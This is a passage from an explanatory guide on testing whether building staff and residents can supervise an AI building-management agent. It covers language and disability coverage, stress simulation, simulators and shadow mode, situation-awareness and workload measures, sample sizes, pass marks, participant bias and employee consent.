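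Translated alarms can contain errors that nobody in the control room would notice. During a 2017 wildfire, a California county used automatic translation for its Spanish warnings, and Grist, an American news site, reports that the "brush" in "brush fire" became the Spanish word for a hairbrush. Many building terms could be mistranslated in a similar way. "Damper" could be translated as "more damp", and the "SAT" in "AHU-07 SAT HI", which means supply air temperature, could be translated as "Saturday".

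One way to prevent this is to check a fixed vocabulary in advance. *Disseminating disaster information to foreign nationals*, from Japan's Cabinet Office, describes official dictionaries with around 7,000 entries in 15 languages, including complete messages for earthquake and tsunami warnings. A tower might need only a few dozen alarm messages. But if the agent writes a new sentence for every alarm, nobody can check the translation before the guard reads it. The owner could require fixed wording for critical alarms and let the agent write freely about everything else.

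The evaluator tests the messages by showing them to people who use that language and asking what they would do next. *Examining Warning Response Among Spanish Speakers in the United States* used 27 think-aloud and semi-structured interviews to study emergency alerts on phones. In a think-aloud interview, people say what they are thinking as they read. This can reveal that somebody understood every word but didn't realise the warning applied to them. The interviewer should speak the participant's language, because an interpreter can choose a clearer word than the one on the screen and give away the answer.

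Some people will also talk to the agent. Speech recognition may struggle with an accent, a stammer or an engineer who mixes two languages in one sentence, and "fifteen" sounds a lot like "fifty" next to a running pump. Participants should make requests in their own words, because a script would use words the vendor knows will work. In a few trials, the agent should repeat the request back with the wrong room, so the evaluator can see whether the speaker notices. Some of these trials should take place in noise. *Non-native speech perception in adverse conditions* (Lecumberri, Cooke and Cutler, 2010) explains that second-language listeners then have to cope with both a poor signal and incomplete knowledge of the language.

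### Disabled participants

Testers can approve the wrong device if they leave disabled users out of the sample, as research on waking people in a fire shows. Bruck and Thomas (2007), in *Waking effectiveness of alarms (auditory, visual and tactile)*, tested 38 hard-of-hearing volunteers aged 18 to 77 during deep sleep. They presented each signal for 30 seconds, paused, and tried again at a higher intensity until the sleeper woke or the signal reached its highest level.

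A low, buzzing 520-hertz tone woke 92% of them at ordinary alarm volume (75 decibels or less). The standard smoke alarm's high-pitched tone, at 3,100 hertz, woke only 56%. Shakers under the mattress or pillow woke 80% to 83% at the strength sold in shops. Strobe lights woke 27%, though they were brighter than the American standard required.

Hearing Review (2007), a trade magazine, noted that all the participants could hear the standard tone when they were awake. An evaluator who played the tone to the same 38 people at a desk in the afternoon would have passed it. The test therefore had to use the right participants while they were asleep. AudiologyOnline reports that a version of the study later appeared in the journal *Ear and Hearing*.

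Bruck and Thomas included no deaf people. Gallaudet University, an American university for deaf and hard-of-hearing students, describes a sleep study that compared deaf, hard-of-hearing and hearing people. The standard smoke detector woke about 90% of the hearing participants and none of the deaf ones. A low-frequency detector woke all the hearing participants and 92% of the hard-of-hearing ones, but only 11% of the deaf ones. An evaluator who recruited only hard-of-hearing people to represent "hearing loss" would therefore have passed a device that failed to wake most deaf participants.

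Gallaudet University's *General Results* reports that a bed shaker that pulsed on and off woke every participant. One that vibrated continuously woke 92% of hearing, 82% of hard-of-hearing and 93% of deaf participants. The 100% result needs some caution, because Bruck and Thomas also used pulsing shakers and woke only about four in five people. The model of shaker or the depth of sleep may explain the difference. Bruck and Thomas also found that people aged 60 or over were less likely to wake to the bed shaker than younger people.

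The same problem applies to the engineer at home. If the agent sends its urgent requests as a high-pitched chime, a hard-of-hearing engineer may sleep through them even if they answered every one in a daytime test. Bruck and Thomas note that many people don't know they have lost hearing, so a short hearing check is more reliable than asking engineers whether they hear well.

Comparable experiments with building agents and blind, wheelchair-using or cognitively disabled people don't seem to exist, so an evaluator has to infer likely problems from the tasks these people would do. Blind operators and residents may use a screen reader, software that speaks the text on a screen or sends it to a braille display. A sighted guard can skim an alarm list, but someone using a screen reader normally hears it in order, and may hear thirteen other alarms before the one for the failed clinic fan. If the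 agent answers a question with a chart, the screen reader may announce only "image". Participants with low vision need separate sessions from blind participants because they may have different problems, such as enlarging the screen until a warning in the corner is out of view.

An agent's evacuation message that directs everyone to the nearest staircase is wrong for a wheelchair user who lives on the seventeenth floor and can't use stairs. The same resident may depend on one powered door, so a small change to its schedule can trap them. Staff who use wheelchairs should try the tasks at the real desk and panels, where reach and force also matter.

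Cognitive disability includes conditions as different as dementia, Down syndrome and brain injury, so one participant can't represent them all. *Thinking and Learning Needs in Emergencies*, an undated guide on a personal website, points out that many people rely on routine and recommends one action per message. The guide isn't experimental evidence, but an evaluator can test both points. If the agent locks the side door at eight and directs residents to the front, a resident with dementia who has used the side door every morning for years may keep trying it. The test should include such a resident, with a carer if one would normally be there, and record what each does.

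Participants should bring their own assistive technology, such as hearing aids, screen readers and communication devices, with their usual settings. If someone has to use a borrowed screen reader at the wrong speed, the results will partly reflect how well they cope with it. The evaluator needs to try the set-up beforehand, because the building's network may block the assistive software or the vendor's demonstration version may lack the labels that the software needs. The rest of the test, including the briefing sheet and the room, also has to be accessible. Thinking aloud doesn't work well while listening to a screen reader, so participants who use one can explain their decisions after each task instead. Deaf participants who sign need an interpreter, and they can't watch the interpreter and the alarm screen at the same time.

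### Putting people under stress safely

Matsuda and colleagues tested their listeners in calm conditions, and expected upset people to do worse in a foreign language. Jung and colleagues set no time limit. The guard at three in the morning, however, may be frightened and have only ten minutes.

An evaluator can add such pressures one at a time, after a calm run for comparison. Time limits should match how quickly the hazard develops. If the clinic's air becomes a problem ten minutes after a fan fails, the guard gets ten minutes, and the readings on the screen worsen over that time. A countdown clock that isn't part of the real system would add anxiety without making the test more realistic.

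It is best to test night guards during a shift they'd be working anyway, while a colleague looks after the real building. Day staff kept up until 3 a.m. would be tired in a different way, and somebody would have to make sure they didn't drive home. To test people in noise, the evaluator can play recordings from the plant room, after checking with a meter that the level and duration won't harm anyone's hearing. People who wear hearing aids should be able to stop the recording at once. Before using flashing lights, the evaluator should ask participants about epilepsy.

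Competing tasks are easy to stage. While an approval request is on the screen, an actor can phone as a tenant whose flat is cold, and a delivery driver can wait at the loading bay. The evaluator should score how the guard handles all three tasks, because a guard who realises that only the approval request counts will ignore the phone.

The session should run on a simulator or a copy of the building's screens that isn't connected to real equipment. Participants need to know that no patient is in danger. They should agree in advance to the kinds of pressure they will face, without being told exactly when, and be able to stop without giving a reason. Someone other than the person running the scenario should watch for distress and be able to end the session.

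Simulations reproduce only part of the stress of a real emergency. They reproduce workload fairly well, because two phone calls during an alarm compete for attention even if the callers are actors. They reproduce fear and responsibility badly, because the guard knows that nobody will be hurt. Surprise is also hard to produce. Bruck and Thomas warn that their results probably overestimate how many people would wake at home, because their volunteers had been screened and were expecting a signal. A guard who has come in for a test also expects something to go wrong. Running long sessions in which almost nothing happens helps a little, as does spreading a few test events over several shifts.

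Being watched can also make some people nervous and cause mistakes they wouldn't make alone, so a test that someone fails under stress is worth repeating before anyone blames the agent's design. But most guards will probably do better in a simulation than in a real emergency, so a narrow pass should worry the owner.

### Which combinations to drop

A test cannot cover every combination of role, knowledge, language, stress and disability. The tower has seven groups: guards, engineers, facility managers, contractors, clinic staff, residents and other occupants, and firefighters. With two levels each of knowledge, language and stress, and five disability categories (none, hearing, sight, movement and cognition), there are 280 combinations. Counting deaf and hard-of-hearing people separately would add more.

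An evaluator can drop a combination if it can't occur, if the difference doesn't affect the task, or if a harder case covers it. For example, if a new guard can read the alarms in a second language on a noisy night, a fluent guard on a quiet night can presumably read them too. This reasoning works for reading and finding things but fails for judgement, because experience can cause mistakes. A guard who has seen 29 correct requests may approve the thirtieth faster than a newcomer would, so the test of approval requests should include both experienced guards and newcomers.

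The tests should include people with disabilities even if none currently work in the building. The owner may hire someone with a disability next month, and may not know which residents or patients have one.

| Group | Combinations to keep | Combinations to drop, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Night guards | New and experienced; second-language readers; hearing loss or low vision; busy night shift | Expert knowledge of ventilation, which the job doesn't require |
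| Engineers | With and without practice at running the plant by hand; hearing loss; awake on site and asleep at home | No knowledge of heating plant, because the owner wouldn't employ them |
| Facility managers | Screen-reader users; people covering for the engineer; interruptions on a phone | Plant-room noise and wheelchair use, as long as all their tasks are on a portable screen |
| Remote contractors | New to this building; second-language readers; several clients calling at once | Noise and door access in the tower, because they work elsewhere |
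| Clinic staff | Second-language speakers; hearing loss; a busy vaccination session | Different levels of plant knowledge, because their task is to say that the clinic is in use |
| Residents and other occupants | Deaf, hard-of-hearing, blind, wheelchair-using and cognitively disabled people; the building's main languages; asleep as well as awake for alarms | Expert knowledge of AI or heating, because the messages must work without it |
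| Firefighters | No knowledge of the agent; noise, gloves and time pressure | Calm sessions with prior training on the agent, because crews may arrive without any |

One participant can represent several kinds of difference, and sometimes should. *Older adults' recognition of medical terminology in hospital noise* (2024) raises the possibility that combinations of listener and speaker characteristics could make speech even harder to understand, and calls for tests with second-language listeners in hospital noise. A hard-of-hearing guard who hears a spoken alarm in a second language beside a running fan may not understand it, even if three other guards can each cope with one of those difficulties.

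The evaluator should list the dropped combinations next to the result, with the reasons. If the contractor later takes a job on site, or the facility manager has to start using a panel on the plant-room wall, the reason for leaving out wheelchair users no longer holds, and the evaluator should add a participant who uses a wheelchair.

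## How is a test built, and how many people does it need?

Evaluators begin with cheaper stages that need few people or none, and save the large group for the finished system. If fifteen guards tested a finished agent whose button for refusing a request had a confusing icon, the second guard would probably get stuck on it, and the remaining thirteen would only confirm the problem. Evaluators also keep watching after the agent starts work, because some problems take months to develop.

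### Inspection and small trials

Expert inspection comes first because it needs no participants. Specialists check the screens against a list of design rules, such as showing the system's current state and letting people undo mistakes, and note every breach. In *Improving Usability in a Smart Building Ecosystem* (Alexandre, Moreira and colleagues, 2026), three experts inspected one smart-building system's management software and its phone apps for occupants and maintenance workers. They found 46 problems, 22 of them in the management software, and rated two as critical. The worst included destructive commands that took effect without confirmation.

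The next stage is a small trial during design, in which a few people attempt tasks and the designers fix the problems that come up. Alexandre and colleagues watched eight people use the three applications while thinking aloud. The experts had already flagged the route to users' permissions as hard to find, and only one of the eight found it without help. Several opened the "Users" section instead, confident that the permissions would be there.

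Alexandre and colleagues report that the trial confirmed every problem the experts had rated moderate or worse, but the published comparison lists only nine of those 36 problems, none of them rated critical. A trial can only confirm problems that come up in its tasks. The trial also didn't show how building staff would cope, since all eight participants worked in technology and had at least a master's degree.

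Medical-device regulators encourage but do not require trials during design. According to Emergo by UL's *US HFRD Usability Testing* (2023), devices rarely pass a validation test without at least one earlier round. Emergo is a consultancy with an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible. Inspection and short trials cannot show how a tired guard treats the thirtieth request after 29 correct ones.

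### Simulators and digital twins

A simulator connects a copy of the operator's screens to a model of the plant, so that closing a damper on the screen changes the simulated airflow. A digital twin is a simulator of one building that takes in that building's real data. With either one, the evaluator can stop the clinic's fan at 3 a.m. for fifteen guards in turn, under the same conditions and without risk to patients. NIST uses a simulated building to test control algorithms, which suggests that much of the necessary equipment already exists.

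A simulator reproduces only what its builders put in. If they assumed that every damper closes fully, guards will never encounter one that sticks. A real room may take three hours to overheat, and fast-forwarding would skip the quiet hours when a guard's attention fades, so at least a few sessions should run at normal speed.

### Shadow mode and limited live use

In shadow mode, the agent reads the building's live data and the evaluator records what the agent would have done, but none of its actions are carried out. This shows how often the agent would send a request at night and how often it would be wrong when a real sensor drifts. The evaluator can then use a realistic number of requests in the simulator. Shadow mode can't show how the building would react to the agent's changes, or how people would respond to its requests, since nobody has to answer them.

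A trial in four American federal buildings ended up close to shadow mode by accident. *Field Validation of a Building Operating System Platform* (Pachuta, Dean and colleagues, 2022) describes how the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) and the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal property, evaluated Nantum, the commercial platform that Wang and colleagues also used. Nantum counted people at the entrances and combined the counts with weather data to decide when ventilation fans should start in the morning and slow down at midday and in the evening.

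Then the pandemic reduced occupancy to less than a fifth of normal. New rules required the fans to run for two hours before and after working hours, which cancelled most of the possible savings. The automatic morning start ran only briefly at the two Texas sites and never at the other two. NREL therefore modelled the savings instead of measuring them, based on when the software would have started and slowed the fans. The modelled savings were 11% for a courthouse in Austin and 5.1% for an office building in Dallas.

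Nantum also predicted each day's peak electricity demand without controlling it, and came within 5% of the metered demand at all four sites. This result is useful for judging the software's accuracy, but it provides no information about the operators.

In the next stage, limited live use, the agent acts for real, but only where a mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse, such as office setpoints on two floors during the day. Staff handle its decisions alongside their other work. One person at the federal sites complained that midday slowdowns were badly timed because the building held only 30 people and six had left. Another advised trying new commands at the end of the day, so that staff can fix a failure before people return.

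Limited live use reveals little about rare emergencies, because the evaluator chooses conditions in which they are unlikely. The choice of site can also make the agent look better than it is. GSA required staff at the trial sites to take training and use the software every day, and for future installations it recommends operators who are willing to hand over control. Choosing willing operators makes sense for a rollout, but a test that does so leaves out the operators most likely to switch the software off.

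The trial didn't set out to measure whether operators noticed a bad command or how quickly they could take back control. Pachuta and colleagues also dropped a planned measure of occupant satisfaction, because the buildings were nearly empty and the automatic control ran inconsistently.

### Going back after several months

After six months, the novelty has worn off, some of the guards are new and the vendor has probably updated the agent. The evaluator can compare the logs with those from the first weeks to see changes in how long people take to answer requests and which functions they have switched off. Repeating one or two simulator exercises is also worthwhile, because an engineer who ran the plant well by hand in March may be out of practice by September.

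People can also abandon automation they seemed to accept at first. *Interface design for lighting and shading controls* (de la Barra, Martinez-Alcaraz and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in Dutch offices, where many people deactivated automated outdoor shades even though they had manual overrides. A one-hour test is unlikely to predict that.

It is hard to tell from a follow-up why behavior changed. If guards answer requests faster in September, researchers can't tell from the log whether the guards have become more skilled or have stopped reading the requests.

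### Turning a critical task into a scenario

A critical task such as "keep fresh air running while the clinic is in use" is too vague to test. The evaluator turns it into a scenario with a start state, an event, a correct response, a time limit and a baseline run, in which people face the same situation without the agent. Two scenarios for the invented tower could look like this:

| Part | Late vaccination session | Failed clinic fan |
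|---|---|---|
| Start state | 6 p.m.; the clinic is still treating patients; the guard has just come on shift and has already answered several correct requests | 3 a.m.; the fan is running; thirteen minor alarms are on the list |
| Event | The agent asks to switch the clinic to recirculated air | The fan stops, and the agent ranks the alarm fourteenth |
| Correct response | Find out that the clinic is open, then refuse or defer | Find the alarm, call the engineer and name the fan |
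| Time limit | None for refusing; approval at any point during the session is a failure | Ten minutes |
| Baseline run | The old timetable will switch the air at 6 p.m. unless somebody extends it | The same fourteen alarms in order of arrival |

The ten-minute limit is based on how quickly the clinic's air becomes unsafe, not on how long guards took in a rehearsal. The evaluator should list acceptable alternative responses before the test, so that if an engineer restores the air in an unexpected way, the scorers don't have to decide on the day whether it counts.

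The baseline run lets the owner judge whether the agent is responsible for a failure. If 13 of 15 guards find the failed fan on the old alarm list and only eight find it on the agent's list, the agent's ranking has probably made things worse. If three find it on the old list and eight on the agent's, the agent seems to help, but seven guards still miss the fan, so the owner can't rely on the arrangement. A small difference could easily be chance. If two separate groups of 15 were equally good and five of the 30 people failed, a split at least as uneven as one failure against four would happen about a third of the time.

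When the same people do both runs, they improve with practice. *Towards an Ergonomic Assessment Framework for Innovative Digital Interfaces* (Colim, Cardoso and colleagues, 2026) reports task times for eight people, apparently the same eight that Alexandre and colleagues tested. Their average time to complete the tasks in the management software fell from 680 seconds on the first attempt to 356 on the second, and errors fell from 15 to 8. If every guard did the baseline run first, testers would mistake this kind of improvement for an effect of the agent. Half the guards should therefore start with the agent and half without it, and the second run should use a different fault of similar difficulty.

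De la Barra and colleagues used a scenario with several of these parts in their office experiment. Twenty people, aged 23 to 40 and working in technical fields, entered a small laboratory office one at a time. They set the lights to 50% and the window shade to halfway, then worked at a computer. The researchers triggered an automatic change to both, and the participants restored their settings. Each person did this with six control layouts in random order and rated each layout on 17 statements. The layouts used switches or a tablet and differed in position and amount of information.

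Participants gave the highest ratings to desk tablets that displayed the current state of the lights and shade. Adding a message to confirm that they had completed the task made no meaningful difference. But when participants imagined sharing the office, only 39% chose the same position for the controls as they had for an office of their own. A scenario should therefore specify who else is in the room.

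Because the researchers told people to restore the settings, the experiment couldn't show who would have noticed the change or bothered to reverse it. De la Barra and colleagues collected ratings and interviews but no data on overrides, and they call for experiments that measure what people do.

### Measuring what people know and how hard they work

Two guards may both refuse the request about the clinic's air, one because the vaccination session is still running and the other because refusing feels safer. Only the first understands the situation. Human-factors researchers call this situation awareness. Mica Endsley, an American engineer, divided it into noticing, understanding and anticipating. A guard with all three notices that airflow in the clinic reads zero, understands that the patients are no longer getting fresh air, and anticipates that the room will soon be unsafe.

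Clark and Renz (2026), of a US Army Corps of Engineers laboratory, apply these levels to operators' screens in *A Situation Awareness Framework for Designing Effective Interfaces for Smart Buildings*. They argue that the screens have become cluttered. They compare three generations of displays for an air-handling unit and find that each new generation showed roughly two to three times as many data elements as the one before, although the equipment's main parts hardly changed.

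The framework has ten principles. A screen should help operators notice what is happening by making overrides and operating modes visible and showing each alarm beside the equipment it concerns. It should help them understand the automation by showing the reason for an automated value as well as the value itself. It should help them anticipate problems by showing where a reading is heading and how close it is to a limit. Operators begin with an overview and open more detailed screens only when they need them.

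Clark and Renz demonstrate the framework with redesigned screens for a chilled-water plant, a new building and a portfolio of buildings, but they didn't test the screens on operators. They recommend that future experiments compare completion time, accuracy in detecting faults, and workload. For now, an evaluator can use the framework as a good source of questions, but not as evidence that the new screens work better.

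To measure situation awareness, the evaluator can freeze the simulation. At a moment the guard can't predict, the clock stops and the screens go blank. The guard answers a few questions, and the simulation continues. For the failed fan, the questions could be:

- Which equipment in the clinic has stopped? (noticing)
- What does that mean for the people in there? (understanding)
- What will happen in the next ten minutes if nobody acts? (anticipating)

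The evaluator then compares the answers with the simulator's record. Low scores for noticing suggest that the alarm is hard to spot on the screen. If the guard notices the alarm but can't say what it means, the wording or the training may be the problem.

Freezing a run to ask questions changes how people behave afterward. A guard who has just answered a question about the clinic's airflow will watch it for the rest of the night. Freezing also favors people who remember readings, though a good engineer may instead know where to look them up. The runs that decide whether the agent passes should therefore have no freezes.

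The usual measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a short questionnaire that people fill in after a task. They rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, how well they think they did, effort and frustration. Each scale runs from 0 to 100, and higher numbers mean a heavier load or worse performance. The full version weights the six scales by how much each mattered to the task, but many evaluators use the plain average. A guard who marks 80, 10, 90, 40, 70 and 60 has an average of 58. No single score marks the point where work becomes too demanding, so the evaluator compares the score with the one from the baseline run.

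Workload scores are meaningful only alongside performance, because a guard who approves everything without reading will report very little effort.

After the federal trial, GSA's webinar follow-up, *Energy Management Information System with Automated System Optimization*, claimed that automated optimisation had "decreased the burden on system operators". Some operators said it took pressure off them, but NREL's findings on ease of operation consist of ratings and comments, without a workload scale or a baseline.

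Physical signals are hard to interpret. Colim and colleagues recorded pupil size and skin conductance, which rises with sweating. Pupils were larger when people used the difficult management software, and brief jumps in skin conductance were also higher on the first attempt. But the steady level of skin conductance was higher with the easier phone app. These readings conflict and come from only eight people, so they don't show which application was more tiring. Most building evaluators would learn more by using a questionnaire and timing the tasks.

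### How many people

Suppose a design problem affects a share p of users. The chance that none of n participants runs into it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If the problem affects one user in ten, the chance of seeing it is 41% with five participants and 79% with fifteen.

This explains the strengths and limits of a popular rule that five users find about 80% of usability problems. Alexandre and colleagues cite it to support their sample of eight. For the formula to give 80% with five people, a problem has to affect about 28% of users. A badly hidden menu may well affect that many. But eight participants have only a 57% chance of revealing a mistake that one guard in ten makes.

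Laura Faulkner tested the five-user rule in *Beyond the five-user assumption* (2003) by drawing many random groups from a larger set of people who had all done the same tasks. Some groups of five found nearly all the known problems, and others missed a large share. Bigger groups were more consistent. Someone who runs a single test with five people can't tell which kind of group they have.

The FDA's 2016 guidance recommends at least 15 people from each user group for a validation test, though manufacturers should check the August 2026 edition for the current number. Fifteen people have a 96% chance of revealing a problem that affects a fifth of users, which supports 15 as a minimum for finding problems. Each group needs its own 15. If a test has five guards, five engineers and five facility managers, a problem that affects one guard in ten has only a 41% chance of showing up.

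Showing that failures are rare takes many more people than finding common problems. Suppose all 15 guards refuse the request about the clinic. If the true failure rate were 18%, a group of 15 would still have no failures about 5% of the time. At 95% confidence, the test therefore can't rule out a failure rate of up to 18%. The evaluator calculates this limit by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p, where p is the failure rate and n is the number of guards tested.

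| Participants from one group | Chance of seeing a problem that affects 10% of users | Highest failure rate still plausible if nobody fails (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 45% |
| 8 | 57% | 31% |
| 15 | 79% | 18% |
| 30 | 96% | 9.5% |
| 59 | 99.8% | 5% |

If one of the 15 fails, the limit rises from 18% to about 28%.

These figures apply only if participants are independent and resemble the people who will do the job. Three guards who do the same scenario five times each don't count as 15 participants, because a guard who misreads the alarm once will probably misread it again. Most towers have only a few guards, so an owner who wants to know about its own guards can test all of them, but a vendor making claims about guards in general has to recruit from many buildings.

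Testing 59 guards is expensive, and a strict rule can also reject good designs. If the true failure rate is 1%, a group of 59 has about a 45% chance of at least one failure. It is probably better to reserve such large tests for the few tasks where a mistake could injure someone, and to add a safeguard that doesn't depend on the guard, such as blocking recirculation whenever the clinic's booking system shows a patient.

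### Setting a pass mark for each critical task

The pass mark for a critical task depends on how bad a failure would be and whether anything else would catch it. For the late vaccination session, the pass mark could be that none of 30 guards approves the request. For an office setpoint that is two degrees too high, the owner might accept three failures in 15, because tenants will complain and the engineer can correct it the next morning.

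Evaluators must also decide how to score people who needed help. Colim and colleagues used a five-point scale: success, success alone but with difficulty, success with the researcher's help, failure, and failure even with help. For a guard who works alone, only the first two should count as passes. Evaluators should ask anyone who fails what they saw and what they thought it meant, even if the group passes, because one failure in 15 may have a cause that a designer can remove.

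An average usability score can't replace these separate pass marks. If everyone completes nine routine tasks and only 40% complete the critical one, the average success rate is still 94%. Questionnaire scores can also hide a serious problem. The maintenance workers' app that Alexandre and colleagues tested got the best score of the three, 80.9 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-question survey. Yet four of the eight participants had trouble finding its chat function. If a technician needs the chat to warn the guard that a fan has stopped, that problem matters more than the score.

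Pachuta and colleagues set a pass mark of 3 out of 5 for staff ratings of how easy Nantum was to operate, and the average rating was 3.99. But only 10 of 21 focus-group participants said they would keep using the automatic control, compared with 20 of 21 for the dashboard. One participant would have accepted automatic control in general but not in a building with a laboratory, where the wrong temperature or humidity could ruin an experiment.

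## How can a test avoid pressing participants to approve of the agent?

Ratings like the 3.99 out of 5 that federal staff gave Nantum are hard to interpret, because people tend to praise what someone shows them, particularly if that person seems to have made it. Even if the evaluator resists pressure to pass the agent, guards who feel pressure to approve of it can still rate it too highly.

### Why people praise what they are shown

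Participants try to work out what the experimenter hopes to find. The psychologist Martin Orne called the cues they use "demand characteristics". In a building test, these might include a remark in the briefing or the vendor's logo on the screen. According to *The Effects of Demand Characteristics on Research Participant Behaviours in Non-Laboratory Settings*, a systematic review, Orne was struck by how helpful participants were. They believed in science and wanted to be "good subjects".

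Politeness has a similar effect, since few people enjoy telling a designer that the design is bad. People also fear looking incompetent. A guard who spent four minutes hunting for the override may say it was easy to find, to avoid admitting to an expert that they were lost.

In *"Yours is Better!"*, Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) measured this bias in 450 short interviews in Bangalore, India. The participants, all men, were 250 drivers of auto rickshaws (three-wheeled taxis) and 200 students at an elite science institute. In the first experiment, an interviewer played the same 21-second music video on two identical phones and asked which looked better, or whether they looked the same. She falsely said that one phone used her new video player.

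Of 200 people, 103 preferred the interviewer's phone, 41 preferred the other and 56 saw no difference, a ratio of 2.5 to 1 in favor of the interviewer's phone. Among rickshaw drivers, the ratio was 5 to 1 (35 against 7) when a foreign interviewer questioned them through a translator, and about 2 to 1 (19 against 9) when a local interviewer spoke to them in their own language. Of the 50 drivers the local interviewer questioned, 22 correctly said that the videos looked the same, compared with 8 of the 50 questioned by the foreign interviewer.

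In the second experiment, one video was visibly worse, with a much lower resolution and half as many frames per second. When the interviewer claimed neither phone as hers, 4 of 50 drivers preferred the bad video. When the local interviewer claimed it, 18 of 50 did. When the foreign interviewer, working with a translator, claimed it, 27 of 50 preferred the bad video and 19 the good one. Students were swayed less, but the number who preferred the bad video still rose from 1 of 50 to 10 of 50 when the foreign interviewer claimed it.

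The jump from 4 drivers to 27 is far too large to be due to chance. The gap between the two interviewers is less certain, since the difference in ratios wasn't significant in the first experiment and was barely significant in the second (p = .049). Dell and colleagues also couldn't separate the effect of the foreigner's status from the effect of the translator's presence.

Many participants gave detailed reasons for their choice. One student watched the same video twice and praised the better frame rate on the interviewer's phone. Dell and colleagues conclude that people seemed to believe what they said. If so, asking guards to be honest won't solve the problem. The script in Bangalore had already asked for an honest opinion.

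### Whether it also changes what people do

Knowing the hypothesis can affect behaviour as well as opinions. In *The good-subject effect* (Nichols and Maner, 2008), an accomplice told 100 participants the study's supposed hypothesis before they did a laboratory task. They tended to act in ways that confirmed it, although this depended partly on their attitude to the experiment or the experimenter. Questions meant to reveal who knew or suspected the hypothesis didn't seem to work well, so an evaluator can't rely on asking guards afterwards whether they guessed the test's purpose and excluding those who did.

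More recent evidence, however, suggests that participants don't change their behaviour to match what researchers expect. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) told some of their 2,252 participants what they expected people to do. In one experiment, participants divided a dollar with a stranger. Of those told that the researchers expected generosity, 57% later named it as the hypothesis, compared with 14% of those told nothing. But those told to expect generosity gave away 35 cents on average and those told nothing gave 32 cents, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The other two experiments, on a moral dilemma and on attitudes towards people's own group, found no effect either.

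These participants were anonymous, had little at stake and never met a researcher. Woodley and colleagues suggest this may explain the result. They also cite a 2025 meta-analysis by Coles, Wyatt and Frank, which found a small effect overall and a larger one in person than online. In a building, tests are usually face to face, and participants may know who will read the report. Evaluators should therefore plan for bias, though they have no reason to expect the five-to-one ratio from Bangalore.

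### When the employer or the landlord is asking

An engineer may feel safest praising the agent if the person asking is an owner who bought it and hopes to save a salary. A night guard from an agency has even less protection, because the owner can ask the agency to send somebody else. Tenants depend on the landlord for repairs and lease renewals, so a resident trapped by the new door schedule may still call it "fine" to avoid seeming difficult.

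Fear of losing their jobs can also make people too critical. An engineer might reject good proposals to show that the building still needs two engineers. Woodley and colleagues cite an experiment in which habitual players of violent video games understated their aggression when they believed the researchers wanted to link it to gaming. Since the bias can go in either direction, an evaluator can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from every rating.

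Companies also deliberately try to win staff over. In the 2026 Commercial Observer trade article *How to Turn Facilities Managers Into Advocates for Autonomous Buildings*, Delphine Clément of Siemens, which sells building technology, advises owners to show teams clear evidence of the benefits and reassure them that the technology will support their roles, not replace them. She also says that teams in an autonomous building don't rely on individual members, which may make engineers worry that they can be replaced.

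An owner can reasonably run a campaign promoting the agent once a test has shown that people can supervise it. If the campaign runs earlier, participants learn from it which answer their employer wants. The evaluator should hold the test before the campaign or recruit people the campaign hasn't reached, and nobody who works on the campaign should brief or interview participants. Guards still need training before a final test, but the training should explain how the agent works and fails, and leave out the savings.

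### Consent given to an employer

Research ethics rules generally require that people take part voluntarily, know what they are agreeing to and can stop without penalty. European data protection law separately requires the evaluator to have a legal basis for recording participants and keeping the data. An employee's consent is rarely a good enough legal basis, so one signed consent form will rarely meet both requirements.

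The European Data Protection Board issues guidance on EU data protection law. Its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) explain that employees are unlikely to feel able to refuse an employer's request, such as a request to fill out assessment forms, without fearing the consequences. Their consent is valid only in exceptional cases, when refusing has no adverse consequences. In one such case, a film crew comes to an office, and employees who don't want to be filmed get equivalent desks elsewhere until the crew leaves.

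WP29, the Board's predecessor, took the same view and applied it to all employment relationships, even those without an employment contract, which may help agency guards. The law firm Birketts describes similar British guidance in *Greek data protection authority fines PwC over unlawful processing of employee data*. The Board's 2020 guidelines recognise that power can be unequal outside employment, though they don't mention landlords. By the same reasoning, a tenant's consent is doubtful if refusing could delay a repair.

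The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), released for consultation in April, advise researchers not to rely on consent if they have any doubt about an imbalance of power. They may be able to use another legal basis, such as a legitimate interest, which can include commercial research. Whether a test of one building's agent counts as scientific research is unclear, so the evaluator should get legal advice.

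Even if the evaluator has a legal basis other than consent for the recordings, it should ask people whether they want to take part. The EDPB treats this consent as separate from the legal basis, and as a way to protect people's dignity and integrity. Hearing checks and questions about epilepsy produce health data, which is subject to stricter law. The simplest precaution is to keep that data from the employer and recruit some of these participants from other buildings.

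### Setting up the test

An evaluator can remove much of the pressure with seven steps:

1. A recruiter who works for neither the owner nor the vendor invites everyone eligible and keeps the list of people who decline. If a manager asks for volunteers in a team meeting, everyone can see who stays silent.
2. The evaluator and the owner agree in writing that managers will see results for groups and faults in the design, but no names, recordings or individual scores.
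3. Everyone gets the same pay whatever they do or say, including people who stop halfway. The EDPB's draft says that covering lost income normally leaves consent free, but a payment that makes up a significant part of someone's regular income is more likely to affect their choice.
4. The interviewer reads a fixed script: "We are testing the system, not you. I didn't design it and I don't sell it. If something confuses you, we need to know. You can stop at any time and you'll still be paid." Every sentence has to be true, so a vendor's employee can't read it.
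5. Participants try two systems, labelled A and B, in random order. Neither has a logo, and nobody says who made them. Ideally, the interviewer doesn't know either.
6. The interviewer's questions make criticism as easy to give as praise.
7. The evaluator records refusals as valid results, whether a guard declines to take part, an engineer switches the agent off or a resident would rather phone somebody, and doesn't quietly replace these people with more willing ones.

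The second step is difficult in a small building. If the tower has one day engineer, a result for "engineers" identifies that person. The evaluator can test engineers from several buildings together, or report only the design faults.

Managers may reasonably object that they need to know if a guard can't find a failed clinic fan. The evaluator should report the danger immediately without naming the guard, and the owner can then retrain all the guards or add a safeguard. If the owner wants to assess each guard's competence, they should use a separate exam, and the guards should know whether they are taking that exam or helping to test the agent.

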